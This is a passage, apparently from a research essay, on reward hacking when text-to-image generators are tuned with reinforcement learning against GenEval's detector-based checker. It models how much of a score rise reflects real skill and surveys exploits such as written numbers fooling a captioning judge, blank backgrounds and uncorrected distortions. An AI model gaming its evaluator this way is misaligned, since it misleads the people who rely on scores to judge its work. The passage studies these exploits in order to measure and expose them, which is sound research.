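where Δμ is the distance that the network's proposal has moved. This average can never be positive, so the ratios tend to sit below 1, and steps with positive advantages rarely reach the upper limit. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang and colleagues measured, the share of steps clipped at that limit stayed at zero.

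The clipping therefore did nothing to limit the push towards high-reward images, regardless of why those images scored highly. Wang and colleagues blame this for the loss of image quality they saw in runs without a KL penalty.

### The training prompts

Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts, with the most prompts for the model's weakest tasks. Of every 17 prompts, seven were about position, five about counting, three about attribute binding (GenEval's two-colours task), one about single colours and one about pairs of objects. None were about single objects.

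The training set excluded the test prompts and versions of them that only swapped the order of the objects. If "a photo of a bird and a skateboard" was in the test, "a photo of a skateboard and a bird" could not be in the training set.

The training and test prompts still have a lot in common. With 80 objects and the numbers two to four, GenEval's counting pattern allows only 240 different prompts, and the test has 80 counting prompts. A generator tested on four handbags was probably trained on two or three handbags. Position prompts can vary more, since 80 objects and four directions allow about 25,000 combinations. In both cases the test shows that the generator can recombine familiar objects, numbers and directions. Liu and colleagues also tested the generator on objects and numbers that were absent from training, and the gains were smaller but still large.

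### Results by task

| Task | Share of training prompts | Before | After | Points added to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 24% | 99% | 12.5 |
| Counting | 29% | 50% | 95% | 7.5 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 52% | 86% | 5.7 |
| Two objects | 6% | 78% | 99% | 3.5 |
| Colours | 6% | 81% | 92% | 1.8 |
| Single object | 0% | 98% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Overall | | 63% | 95% | |

(The last column is each task's gain divided by six. Rounding makes the column add up to slightly less than 32.)

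Position and counting account for almost two-thirds of the rise. Position went from the generator's worst task to one of its best, with a score well above the 75% that Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4o. Explaining the 95% therefore mainly means explaining the gains on these two tasks, which the checker scores from the detector's boxes and not with the colour classifier.

Counting improved sooner than position. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists Flow-GRPO's results after 3,800 of its roughly 5,600 training steps. (A training step is one update of the network, not a denoising step.) The overall score was then 88%. Counting had reached 90%, close to its final value, while position was at 83% and rose another 16 points by the end of training.

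The steep rise in the GenEval score comes from training on the GenEval reward, not from further training in itself. Wang and colleagues also used Flow-GRPO to train the same base model on other rewards, then ran GenEval. A reward based on human preferences left the score at 67%, and a reward for legible text lowered it to 52%, while the GenEval reward raised it to 94%. The runs with other rewards were shorter, but the gap is too large for that to be the likely reason.

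How the program uses the reward also matters. Liu and colleagues tried simpler methods, such as fine-tuning the generator on the best image in each group, and Flow-GRPO beat them all by a wide margin. Unlike fine-tuning on the best images, Flow-GRPO also learns from the bad ones, by making the steps that produced them less likely.

### One checker for training and testing

The official GenEval pipeline supplied both the training rewards and the test score, so new test prompts do not make the test independent of training. If the generator has learned to leave clear gaps between giraffes because the detector misses half-hidden ones, the same spacing helps on a new prompt for four zebras. Learned patterns that lead the pipeline to accept incorrect images also carry over to new prompts.

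### Later methods got there faster

Wang and Yu reproduced Flow-GRPO's score by training the same base model with Liu and colleagues' code, reaching 95% without a KL penalty and 97% with one. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in the line of research that Flow-GRPO started, although it mistakenly describes the rise from 63% to 95% as a text-rendering result. Several of the newer methods score higher on GenEval after much less training.

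He et al. sped up training by changing how much weight each denoising step gets. They added randomness at one step at a time and measured how much the final reward, a human-preference score, varied. It varied a lot when they changed early steps and hardly at all when they changed the last ones, which fits the idea that the layout of a picture settles early. Flow-GRPO's formula gives the late steps more influence on the network. After 1,200 training steps, the GenEval score was 92% with this corrected, compared with 82% without the correction.

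Other methods don't need the random sampler. Xue and colleagues take a finished image, mix it with fresh noise as in the generator's original training, and weight the usual training error by the image's advantage. This moves the network's prediction towards images with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains on finished images, with separate terms for good and bad ones. Choi and colleagues compared many combinations of these design choices and concluded that working from the finished image mattered more than the exact form of the objective.

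| Method | GenEval score | Training reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues) | 95% | about 5,600 steps |
| TempFlow-GRPO (He and colleagues) | 97% | 3,800 steps; 95% after about 2,000 |
| Flow-CPS (Wang and Yu) | 94% without KL penalty, 97% with it | faster than Flow-GRPO |
| Advantage Weighted Matching (Xue and colleagues) | 98.5% | 95% with about a sixteenth of Flow-GRPO's GPU time |
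| DiffusionNFT (Zheng and colleagues) | 98% | within 1,000 steps |
| GRPO-Guard (Wang and colleagues) | 95% | 1,860 steps, no KL penalty |
| Finished-image method of Choi and colleagues | 95% | 90 GPU hours |

The training figures are only roughly comparable, because a step can involve different amounts of work and the papers' baselines differ. Flow-GRPO scores 88% after 3,800 steps in He and colleagues' table but 94% after 1,860 steps in Wang and colleagues' run. The KL penalty probably explains much of that difference, because Wang and colleagues left it out and Liu and colleagues found that it slows training. Xue and colleagues report the saving in GPU time as about sixteenfold in the text of their paper but eightfold in a figure caption.

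Zheng and colleagues and Choi and colleagues report a starting score of 24% rather than 63% for the same Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because they ran it without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. More than half of the rise from 24% to 98% therefore only recovers the improvement that guidance already provides in the base model.

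I don't read much into the ranking at the top of the table, because Wang and Yu's rerun of Flow-GRPO scored two points above the original, a difference as large as many of the gaps between methods. They describe GenEval performance as close to saturation.

All the runs in the table started from the same base model and used GenEval's checker for both the reward and the score, so the seven near-perfect scores are not seven separate confirmations that the generator can count. They show that reinforcement learning reliably trains the generator to satisfy this checker and can do so quickly. There is less evidence for other generators. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a related method, DanceGRPO, raising its score from 63% to 80% in 1,260 steps.

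### The claim of very little reward hacking

Liu and colleagues claim that very little reward hacking occurred, but their claim covers image quality and diversity, not whether counts and positions were correct. They used four automatic measures to test quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates.

| Measure | What it rates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | visual appeal | 5.39 | 5.25 |
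| DeQA | distortion and other technical flaws | 4.07 | 4.01 |
| ImageReward | human preference, including fit to the prompt | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| UnifiedReward | human preference | 3.33 | 3.51 |

Two measures fell slightly and two rose, which supports the claim about quality for this run. The rise in ImageReward is also slight evidence that the generator still follows ordinary prompts. Maintaining image quality depended on the KL penalty, since a run without it also scored 95% on GenEval but produced clearly worse images. The evidence on diversity is weaker, because none of the four measures compares images with one another, and Liu and colleagues rely on sample pictures for that part of the claim.

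Later papers mostly use the term "reward hacking" in the same way. Wang and colleagues, for example, track it by averaging three automatic measures of image quality. They add that better clipping cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself.

Liu and colleagues qualify their claim in the paper's discussion of limitations, writing that "occasional reward hacking occurs for certain prompts". They do not say which prompts or how many.

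## What a rise in the score can consist of

Three numbers, each measured before and after training, determine how much of the 32-point rise consists of correct images. The true correctness rate, q, is the share of images that careful human judges say match the prompt. The acceptance rate, a, is the share of correct images that the checker passes, and the false-pass rate, b, is the share of wrong images that it passes.

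### The score as a sum of two parts

Every image that passes is either correct or wrong, so the score S is

S = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose people would call 70 of a generator's 100 images correct, and the checker passes 84% of those and 14% of the other 30. Then 58.8 correct images and 4.2 wrong ones pass, for a score of 63%. The three rates are invented, but they reproduce the starting score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

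*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the equation to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies their correction to automatic judges by hand-labeling a sample, estimating a and b from it, and solving for the true rate, q = (S − b)/(a − b).

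General skill raises q, but so does skill that works only on prompts written like the benchmark's, because q is defined for a particular set of prompts. Only changing the prompts can distinguish the two. Drawing correct scenes in a form that the detector recognises more easily raises a, and drawing more wrong images that get past the detector raises b.

The rise in the score then splits exactly into three parts:

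ΔS = Δq·(ā − b̄) + q̄·Δa + (1 − q̄)·Δb

Δ is the value after training minus the value before, and a bar marks the average of the two. The table applies the formula to the example generator and to three hypothetical results of training it, each scoring 95%.

| Generator | q | a | b | Score | Points from q | Points from a | Points from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 84% | 14% | 63% | – | – | – |
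| After, mostly skill | 97% | 97.5% | 14% | 95% | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| After, mixed | 90% | 98% | 64% | 95% | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| After, no added skill | 70% | 100% | 83% | 95% | 0 | 11 | 21 |

(Rounding makes the mixed row add up to slightly less than 32.)

The last row is possible but extreme, since the checker would have to pass five of every six wrong images. A score of 95% requires q to be at least (0.95 − b)/(1 − b), even if the checker accepts every correct image. This minimum is 94% when b is 14%, 90% when b is 50% and 75% when b is 80%. So a tuned generator's true accuracy can be far below its score only if the checker passes most of its wrong images.

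Fixing errors that the checker already catches can also raise b, so a higher b doesn't prove that the generator has learned a trick. Suppose that 24 of the example generator's 30 wrong images contain plain errors that never pass, and the other six contain subtle ones that pass 70% of the time. If training fixes all the plain errors and leaves the subtle ones, b rises from 14% to 70%, but the number of wrong images that pass stays at 4.2 in 100. The product (1 − q)·b measures that number directly, so it is a better guide to exploitation than b alone. It is about 6 in 100 in the mixed row and 25 in 100 in the last row.

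The split also depends on what counts as correct. GenEval's official rule accepts surplus objects except in the counting task, whereas the training reward reaches its maximum only when the detector finds exactly the requested number. Zhang and Liu scored the same images both ways. The score rose from 64% to 94% under the official rule and from 51% to 91% under the exact rule. The gap between the two rules comes from images with surplus objects, which were 13% of the base model's images and under 3% of the tuned model's. If surplus objects count as errors, the official score understates the improvement by about ten points, assuming the detector counts accurately.

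### What the audited scores allow

Kamath and colleagues' audit gives S and q for eight generators, but not a or b. We can calculate limits on a and b from their figures with simple arithmetic, though their paper does not do this.

Since S is at least q·a, a is at most S/q. This ceiling is 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as found earlier, 0.90 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (69.6/77.0) and 0.93 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (69.8/75.2). If one of these generators made no mistakes but still drew the same kind of image, it could not score above its ceiling. The real limit is probably lower, because the ceilings assume that no wrong image passes. If the checker passed 10% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's wrong images, for example, a would be 0.87. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the checker's score is higher than the human score, so some wrong images must have passed, and b is at least 0.04.

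The tuned generator's score sets a lower limit on a. S is a weighted average of a and b, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the checker passes correct images more often than wrong ones, a score of 95% means that a is at least 0.95, however many of the images are correct. That is above the ceiling for each of the three generators, which suggests that training changed the kind of image the generator draws, as well as how often it gets the scene right.

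The same reasoning shows why a and b must be measured again after training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that applying error rates measured on one model to another requires assuming judge invariance, meaning that the judge errs at the same rates on both. With the example's rates of a = 84% and b = 14%, the correction turns a score of 95% into a true rate of (0.95 − 0.14)/(0.84 − 0.14), or 116%. A true rate can't exceed 100%, so at least one of the two rates would have to have changed.

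These bounds have several weaknesses:

- The audit did not include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before or after training. Its acceptance rate may have been higher than its relatives' from the start.
- With one image per prompt, chance alone could move the ceilings by about three points, so the 0.93 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is not clearly below 0.95.
- Overall scores mix tasks. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct images on an easy task and 75% on a hard one, and a generator goes from 20% to 90% correct on the hard task while staying at 95% on the easy one. Its overall acceptance rate falls from 92% to 85%, although the checker is exactly as strict as before. With other numbers, the same effect could push the rate up.

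A higher acceptance rate may also be harmless. Four giraffes standing apart are also easier for people to count, and many users would prefer that picture to one with a half-hidden giraffe. The higher rate matters mainly to someone comparing generators by their scores, because the points it adds don't represent additional correct images. The bound is evidence that the generator has learned something about the checker, but it isn't evidence against the skill, since a generator with 97% correct images satisfies it as easily as one with 80%.

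### Why optimisation finds the checker's errors

Training favours pictures that pass, and a short calculation shows how strongly a mistake by the checker can steer it. With a KL penalty, the program tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's range of pictures has moved from the base model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. As He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, set out, the best possible result gives each picture x the probability

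p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where p_ref(x) is its probability under the base model, R(x) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because the whole objective equals β·log Z minus β times the divergence from p*, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the tuned model matches p* exactly. For any two pictures, Z cancels out:

p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = [p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂)]·exp((R(x₁) − R(x₂))/β)

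Of the two earlier pictures for "a photo of four giraffes", the wrong one, with a blurred fifth giraffe, gets a reward of 1, and the correct one, with a half-hidden giraffe, gets 0.75. If the base model generates them equally often, this mistaken difference of 0.25 shifts the odds toward the wrong picture as follows.

| β | Odds of wrong to correct | Share of the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
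| 0.25 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 148 to 1 | 99% |

A small, consistent error in the reward can therefore become a nearly complete preference for the wrong picture. These values of β are not comparable with the settings in released training code, because that code applies the penalty to rewards rescaled within each group. The formula also describes the optimum of training, which real runs may never reach.

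Only R(x) and p_ref(x) appear in the formula, so a correct image and a wrong one with the same reward get the same boost. This produces the mixed row of the earlier table. If the reward is pass or fail, and every prompt is like the average one, raising the example generator's score from 63% to 95% multiplies the probability of each passing image relative to each failing one by about 11. The share of correct images then rises from 70% to 90%, and b rises from 14% to 64%, so the generator improves and exploits the checker at the same time. If the optimisation continued until every image passed, 93% would be correct, because that is the share of correct images among those that passed at the start (58.8 of 63).

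Zhang and Liu had the detector choose among eight images from the base model, which favours passing pictures without training the generator. On the five tasks other than position, this recovered 90% of the gain from training, so most of that gain could come from drawing the base model's passing pictures more often. On position, it recovered only 41%. The tuned model did about equally well on position prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 tries and on those it had solved several times (91% to 97%). Drawing each prompt's existing passing pictures more often cannot explain this. Zhang and Liu suggest that successes on some prompts improved layouts on others.

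The KL penalty holds back improvement as well as exploitation. In the GARDO experiments, He and colleagues compared two otherwise similar 2,000-step runs on GenEval, which reached 94% without the penalty and 81% with it.

### Random errors and errors a generator can learn

An imperfect checker does not always lead to exploitation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed group-relative training of language models with a reward that has false passes and false rejections. They derived the same equation for the average reward and found that the direction of learning depends only on a − b. Accuracy climbs towards 100% if the difference is positive, with the errors only slowing the climb, and collapses if it is negative. In their experiments on writing Python programs, the direction changed at zero, as predicted.

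This result differs from the 93% limit in the previous example because the two calculations assume different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so no wrong answer scores higher on average than a correct one. GenEval's errors depend on what is in the picture. If the detector misses blurred giraffes behind trees, it will tend to miss them again, and the generator can learn to draw them.

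Gupta and Joshi (2026) found this distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of maths questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 86%. In that same study, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that a checker's error rates shift as the model improves. Their evidence comes from text, but the argument from the reward formula applies to images as well. A low b before training is therefore weak reassurance if the few errors it covers are easy to repeat.

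### When a reward counts as hackable

Researchers use "reward hacking" for several different things, so a formal definition helps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from two requirements. The reward must have been a reasonable stand-in for the true goal, or else deliberately rewarding failure would count as hacking. There must also be a threshold below which the result is bad enough to count. They use the base model for both:

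- The reward used in training is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward on the base model's own behaviour.
- Reward hacking occurs if a model optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base model. The proxy is hackable if this happens for at least one model that is optimal under the proxy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But when the program optimises speed, its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

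GenEval's checker meets the first condition whenever a is greater than b. For pass-or-fail judgments, the correlation is (a − b)·√(q(1 − q)/(S(1 − S))), which is 0.66 for the example generator. The checker is also hackable in principle. A generator would score 100% with no correct images if, for every prompt, it drew a wrong picture that the detector accepts. This requires only that such pictures exist, whether or not any training run finds them.

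Whether a run counts as hacking depends on what the true reward is. If the true reward is correctness, a run counts only if q falls below its starting value. For the example generator at a score of 95%, fewer than 70% of images would be correct in that case, and more than 83% of the wrong ones would pass. The mixed row is not hacking by this standard, even though the number of wrong images that pass has grown by half. The definition compares only totals, so it can miss a fair amount of exploitation when skill also rises a lot.

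The answer changes if the true reward is image quality. The GARDO paper uses the same inequality, and its GenEval run without a KL penalty shows the conflict between the benchmark score and image quality.

| Measure | What it rates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | the training goal | 63% | 95% |
| CLIPScore | similarity of image and prompt | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| HPSv3 | human preference | 9.70 | 6.73 |
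| Aesthetic Score | visual appeal | 5.07 | 4.80 |
| Diversity | variety among images for one prompt | 21.8 | 15.6 |

He and colleagues call this severe reward hacking, which is correct if the goal was attractive or varied pictures. If the goal was correct scenes, the table shows no evidence of hacking, and if the goal combined these qualities, the answer depends on how much weight each one gets. *GDRO* (2026) reports a similar split for the generator FLUX.1. Flow-GRPO training on GenEval lowered an automatic judge's ratings for coherence and style but not for agreement with the prompt. A claim that a GenEval run did or did not involve reward hacking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the true reward.

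Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base model, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

where r is the correlation and χ² measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. In the mixed row, χ² is 0.44, and the formula guarantees that at least 81% of the images are correct (the actual figure is 90%). But χ² grows quickly when a generator starts drawing pictures that the base model hardly ever drew. The guarantee then disappears, which is a problem for position prompts, where training produced layouts that the base model almost never drew.

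### True and measured reward during training

The standard picture of over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the true one peaks and then falls, comes from work on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward along the way. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

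- d·(α − γ·d) when they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward
- d·(α − γ·log d) under reinforcement learning

with α and γ fitted separately for each method and proxy. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2γ) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Between those points, more optimisation does harm, but the model is still better than the base model. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would only call it hacking after the second point. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave higher gold rewards. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

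They also worked out that if the proxy contains independent noise that varies as much as the true reward, and both follow bell curves, half of every gain in the proxy is real. The true reward then grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. If it does fall, there must be another cause, such as errors that become more common as the model moves away from its starting behaviour.

Later work describes more varied outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks every output correctly. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pass-or-fail example above is the first case, because as long as a is greater than b, making the base model's passing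 images more likely always increases the share of correct ones. That share could fall only on prompts where wrong images pass more often than correct ones, or if the generator started to draw new kinds of wrong images that pass.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how much optimisation a proxy can support. In the model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence from the base model. Moving further from the base model than the data supports adds no true reward and may reduce it. Experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M. The formula doesn't apply directly to GenEval, because GenEval's detector learned from labelled photographs rather than comparisons of generated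 images, so there is no M to use.

GenEval's reward also has a maximum, unlike the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which could keep climbing. Once nearly every image in a group gets the maximum reward, the score can hardly rise further. If it stays flat at 95% or 98%, the true correctness rate could still be rising, have levelled off or have begun to fall.

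## What generators learn to do when a checker is the reward

Researchers who have examined high-reward images keep reporting the same few oddities. Each corresponds to something the checker gets wrong or does not score.

| What the checker misreads or leaves out | What generators drew | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It takes written words as evidence of a number | A misspelled number above the wrong number of animals | Wrong images pass |
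| It reads malformed letters as the intended ones | Words with missing or extra strokes | Wrong images pass |
| It recognises some correct images more easily than others | Very large, straight lettering | Correct images pass more often |
| It ignores whatever the prompt does not name | Blank backgrounds and flat drawings | Usually none |
| It ignores an object's shape once the object has a label | Bent, duplicated and merged objects | Usually none |
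| It judges one image at a time | Nearly identical images for one prompt | None |

An image with a blank background can be unsuitable for most uses and still show exactly four giraffes. Flaws like this are therefore weak evidence about whether the score is right.

### A number written into the picture

The clearest case of a wrong count earning a high reward comes from Black and colleagues, who used LLaVA, an open vision-language model, instead of an object detector. LLaVA wrote a short description of each image, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning appeared in that description. If the prompt asked for six animals, an image scored well when LLaVA's description mentioned six, for whatever reason. The generator exploited this weakness when it wrote "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

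Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, the term Goh and colleagues used in 2021 for the same weakness in CLIP. Sample pictures in an appendix show that a generator can find such a trick, but Black and colleagues don't report how often it happened. For their other sample pictures, they picked the last version of each model before its images began to deteriorate. They add on their project page that enough training destroyed any meaningful image content with every reward they tried.

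This trick would not work on GenEval's detector, which only returns boxes for its 80 kinds of object, so painting the word "four" into an image would not add a giraffe box. The colour step may be less safe because it relies on CLIP, and the word "purple" written across a brown bear might raise the score for purple. That is only an inference from the checker's design.

The same experiments had a milder side effect. On prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the images followed the prompt much better after training, and nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Pictures of animals doing human activities are mostly illustrations, so the model may pick up the style as it learns to draw these scenes. Or simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise, in which case the style raises the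 acceptance rate. They did not test which is right.

### Objects that keep their label when their shape goes wrong

Hong and colleagues studied a detector reward more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, an open generator from DeepSeek, on several rewards separately, for about 3,000 steps each, and tracked eight automatic measures during training. One reward came from Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any objects named in a text, not just those on a fixed list.

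When the detector supplied the reward, its score rose steadily, but measures of human preference, visual appeal and technical quality clearly fell. VQAScore, a separate question-answering measure of agreement with the prompt, did not rise consistently.

The images also became simpler, with the requested objects in the middle and little else. A version trained on HPS, a model of human preference, instead moved towards vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and its measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Both versions started from the same generator and used the same training prompts, so the reward probably caused the difference.

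Under every reward, objects came out bent, duplicated or broken up, limbs appeared twice, and separate things merged, as in a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove these flaws, Hong and colleagues scored their 202 pairs of clean and distorted images with each reward.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
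| ORM (model that judges agreement with the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score (visual appeal) | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The detector rarely scored the distorted image above the clean one. Of the 59 pairs with different scores, the clean image scored higher in 46. Usually the detector missed the flaw. For example, both images for "a photo of a bird above a scissors", a prompt in GenEval's style, earned the full reward of 1.

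When two images tie on reward, group-relative training gives them equal advantages, so it does nothing to discourage the distorted one. Bent rackets can then become more common by accident, or because they appear alongside something that earns a reward. By contrast, HPS would have pushed the generator towards the distorted image in 94 pairs.

Hong and colleagues chose the pairs because one image had a visible flaw, so 143 ties out of 202 is not the rate at which flawed images pass in ordinary use. The test also concerned malformed objects and did not measure how often the detector accepts the wrong number of objects.

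Other results in the paper make the decline less clear-cut. Hong and colleagues also ran the tuned generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, the image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o judged the images. A second benchmark, LMM4LMM, used two language models fine-tuned as judges. The paper's supplement gives the figures for the version of Janus-Pro with seven billion parameters instead of one billion.

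| Measure | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, consistency with the prompt | 0.242 | 0.291 | 0.434 | 0.445 |
| WISE, realism | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.547 | 0.517 |
| WISE, aesthetics | 0.379 | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.544 |
| LMM4LMM, agreement with the prompt | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.542 | 0.557 |
| LMM4LMM, visual quality | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.439 | 0.442 |

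("After" means after training on the detector reward alone.)

Agreement with the prompt rose on both benchmarks for both models, although the larger model gained little on WISE. A trick specific to Grounding DINO would not obviously improve a generator's score when GPT-4o judges its pictures of mooncakes, so some of the improvement seems to be general. If the true goal is agreement with the prompt, at least as these judges score it, these runs don't meet Hong and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

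Whether training lowers image quality depends on how it is measured. For the small model, GPT-4o rated realism higher after training, while the automatic quality measures that Hong and colleagues tracked during training went down. The larger model lost some realism. It seems well supported that training on a detector simplifies scenes and leaves distortions uncorrected, but less certain that it makes images worse overall.

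### Blank backgrounds and flat drawings

Papers on GenEval training report the same shift towards simple scenes. When *GDRO* used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1, most background detail had disappeared by the time the score reached 85%, and some images were almost flat drawings at 89%. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a different algorithm and saw missing backgrounds "even when the target objects are correctly generated", a problem they say can appear very early in training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats white backgrounds as a sign of reward hacking in DiffusionNFT, one of the faster successors to Flow-GRPO.

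*GDRO* also had a separate model, UnifiedReward, rate the images on a scale from 1 to 5.

| FLUX.1 version | Agreement with the prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GenEval score of 85% | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| GenEval score of 89% | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |

The paper convincingly explains the first column. GenEval's prompts name only objects, numbers, colours and positions, so an image can lose its whole background and still match the prompt. The declines in the other two columns are at most 0.15 points. *GDRO* calls the 89% version "severely hacked", a description that rests more on the sample pictures than on these ratings.

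An empty background might increase the training reward, because the generator can lose part of that reward if the detector mistakes something in the background for a fifth giraffe. Zhang and Liu measured a sharp drop in surplus objects after training, which fits this explanation.

But backgrounds can disappear for other reasons. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for images with a small file size, with no detector involved, and the generator also removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. A white background does not prove that the detector's habits shaped the picture. Someone could test whether they did by placing the same giraffes in front of a busy scene and rerunning the detector.

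Many of these pictures are correct. Four giraffes on a white background satisfy the prompt "a photo of four giraffes". A flat drawing of four giraffes is more doubtful because it isn't a photo, but GenEval's checker has no rule about that.

### Two runs with the same score

Liu and colleagues give the best evidence of how much the GenEval score can miss. Their GenEval runs reached the same score with and without the KL penalty, but image quality on the DrawBench prompts differed sharply.

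| Measure | Base model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

The run with the penalty lost 0.06 points on DeQA, while the run without it lost 1.30. A reader who saw only their GenEval scores could not tell the two generators apart. The damage also appeared on prompts unlike those used in training.

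The generator trained without the penalty scored about half as high as the base model on ImageReward, which suggests that it may follow ordinary prompts less well than before. But ImageReward combines how well an image matches its prompt with how good it looks, so poor image quality could explain the whole drop.

Researchers disagree about what the penalty does. Liu and colleagues argue that it does more than mimic early stopping, because their run with the penalty took longer but reached the same score as the run without it and kept its image quality. Liang and colleagues found that it mainly slows training. At similar rewards, their runs with and without it produced images with similar faults.

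Liu and colleagues have the stronger evidence on image quality because they report five measures at equal scores, while Liang and colleagues describe the faults as "qualitatively similar". But DeQA measures distortion and other technical flaws, and Liang and colleagues were mostly concerned with missing backgrounds and repeated layouts. A generator could keep a DeQA score of 4.01 and still leave out backgrounds, so the penalty may prevent technical flaws but only delay the problems Liang and colleagues describe.

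Comparing runs at equal scores matters because the faults tend to get worse as training continues. The penalty can hold the score back, as in the GARDO runs of He and colleagues, and a generator with a lower score usually looks better simply because the reward has changed it less. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares methods only once they reach a GenEval score of 95% or 96%. It measures how far each generator has drifted and how varied its images are, using 64 images per prompt.

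Variety needs its own measurement because even a perfect checker of single images would miss a loss of variety across images. Liu and colleagues saw such a loss when they trained on PickScore, a model of human preference, without the KL penalty. Image quality held up, but different starting noise led to nearly the same picture. The update rule would not correct this either, since it learns from differences in reward within a group, and 24 identical pictures all get the same reward.

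### Rewards for legible text

Some researchers train generators to draw legible writing, and their checker is an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which finds text in an image and reads it. Like an object detector, it was built for recognising things in images, not for judging generators. The reward that Liu and colleagues used is

r = max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the number of characters requested and N_e is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the text the program read into the requested text. If the prompt asks for a sign saying "speed" and the program reads "sped", one letter is missing and the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

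An early attempt, *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), used an OCR reward to make stylised letters easier to read, but the generator began drawing many small copies of the same letter. A penalty based on the number of characters the OCR program found fixed this.

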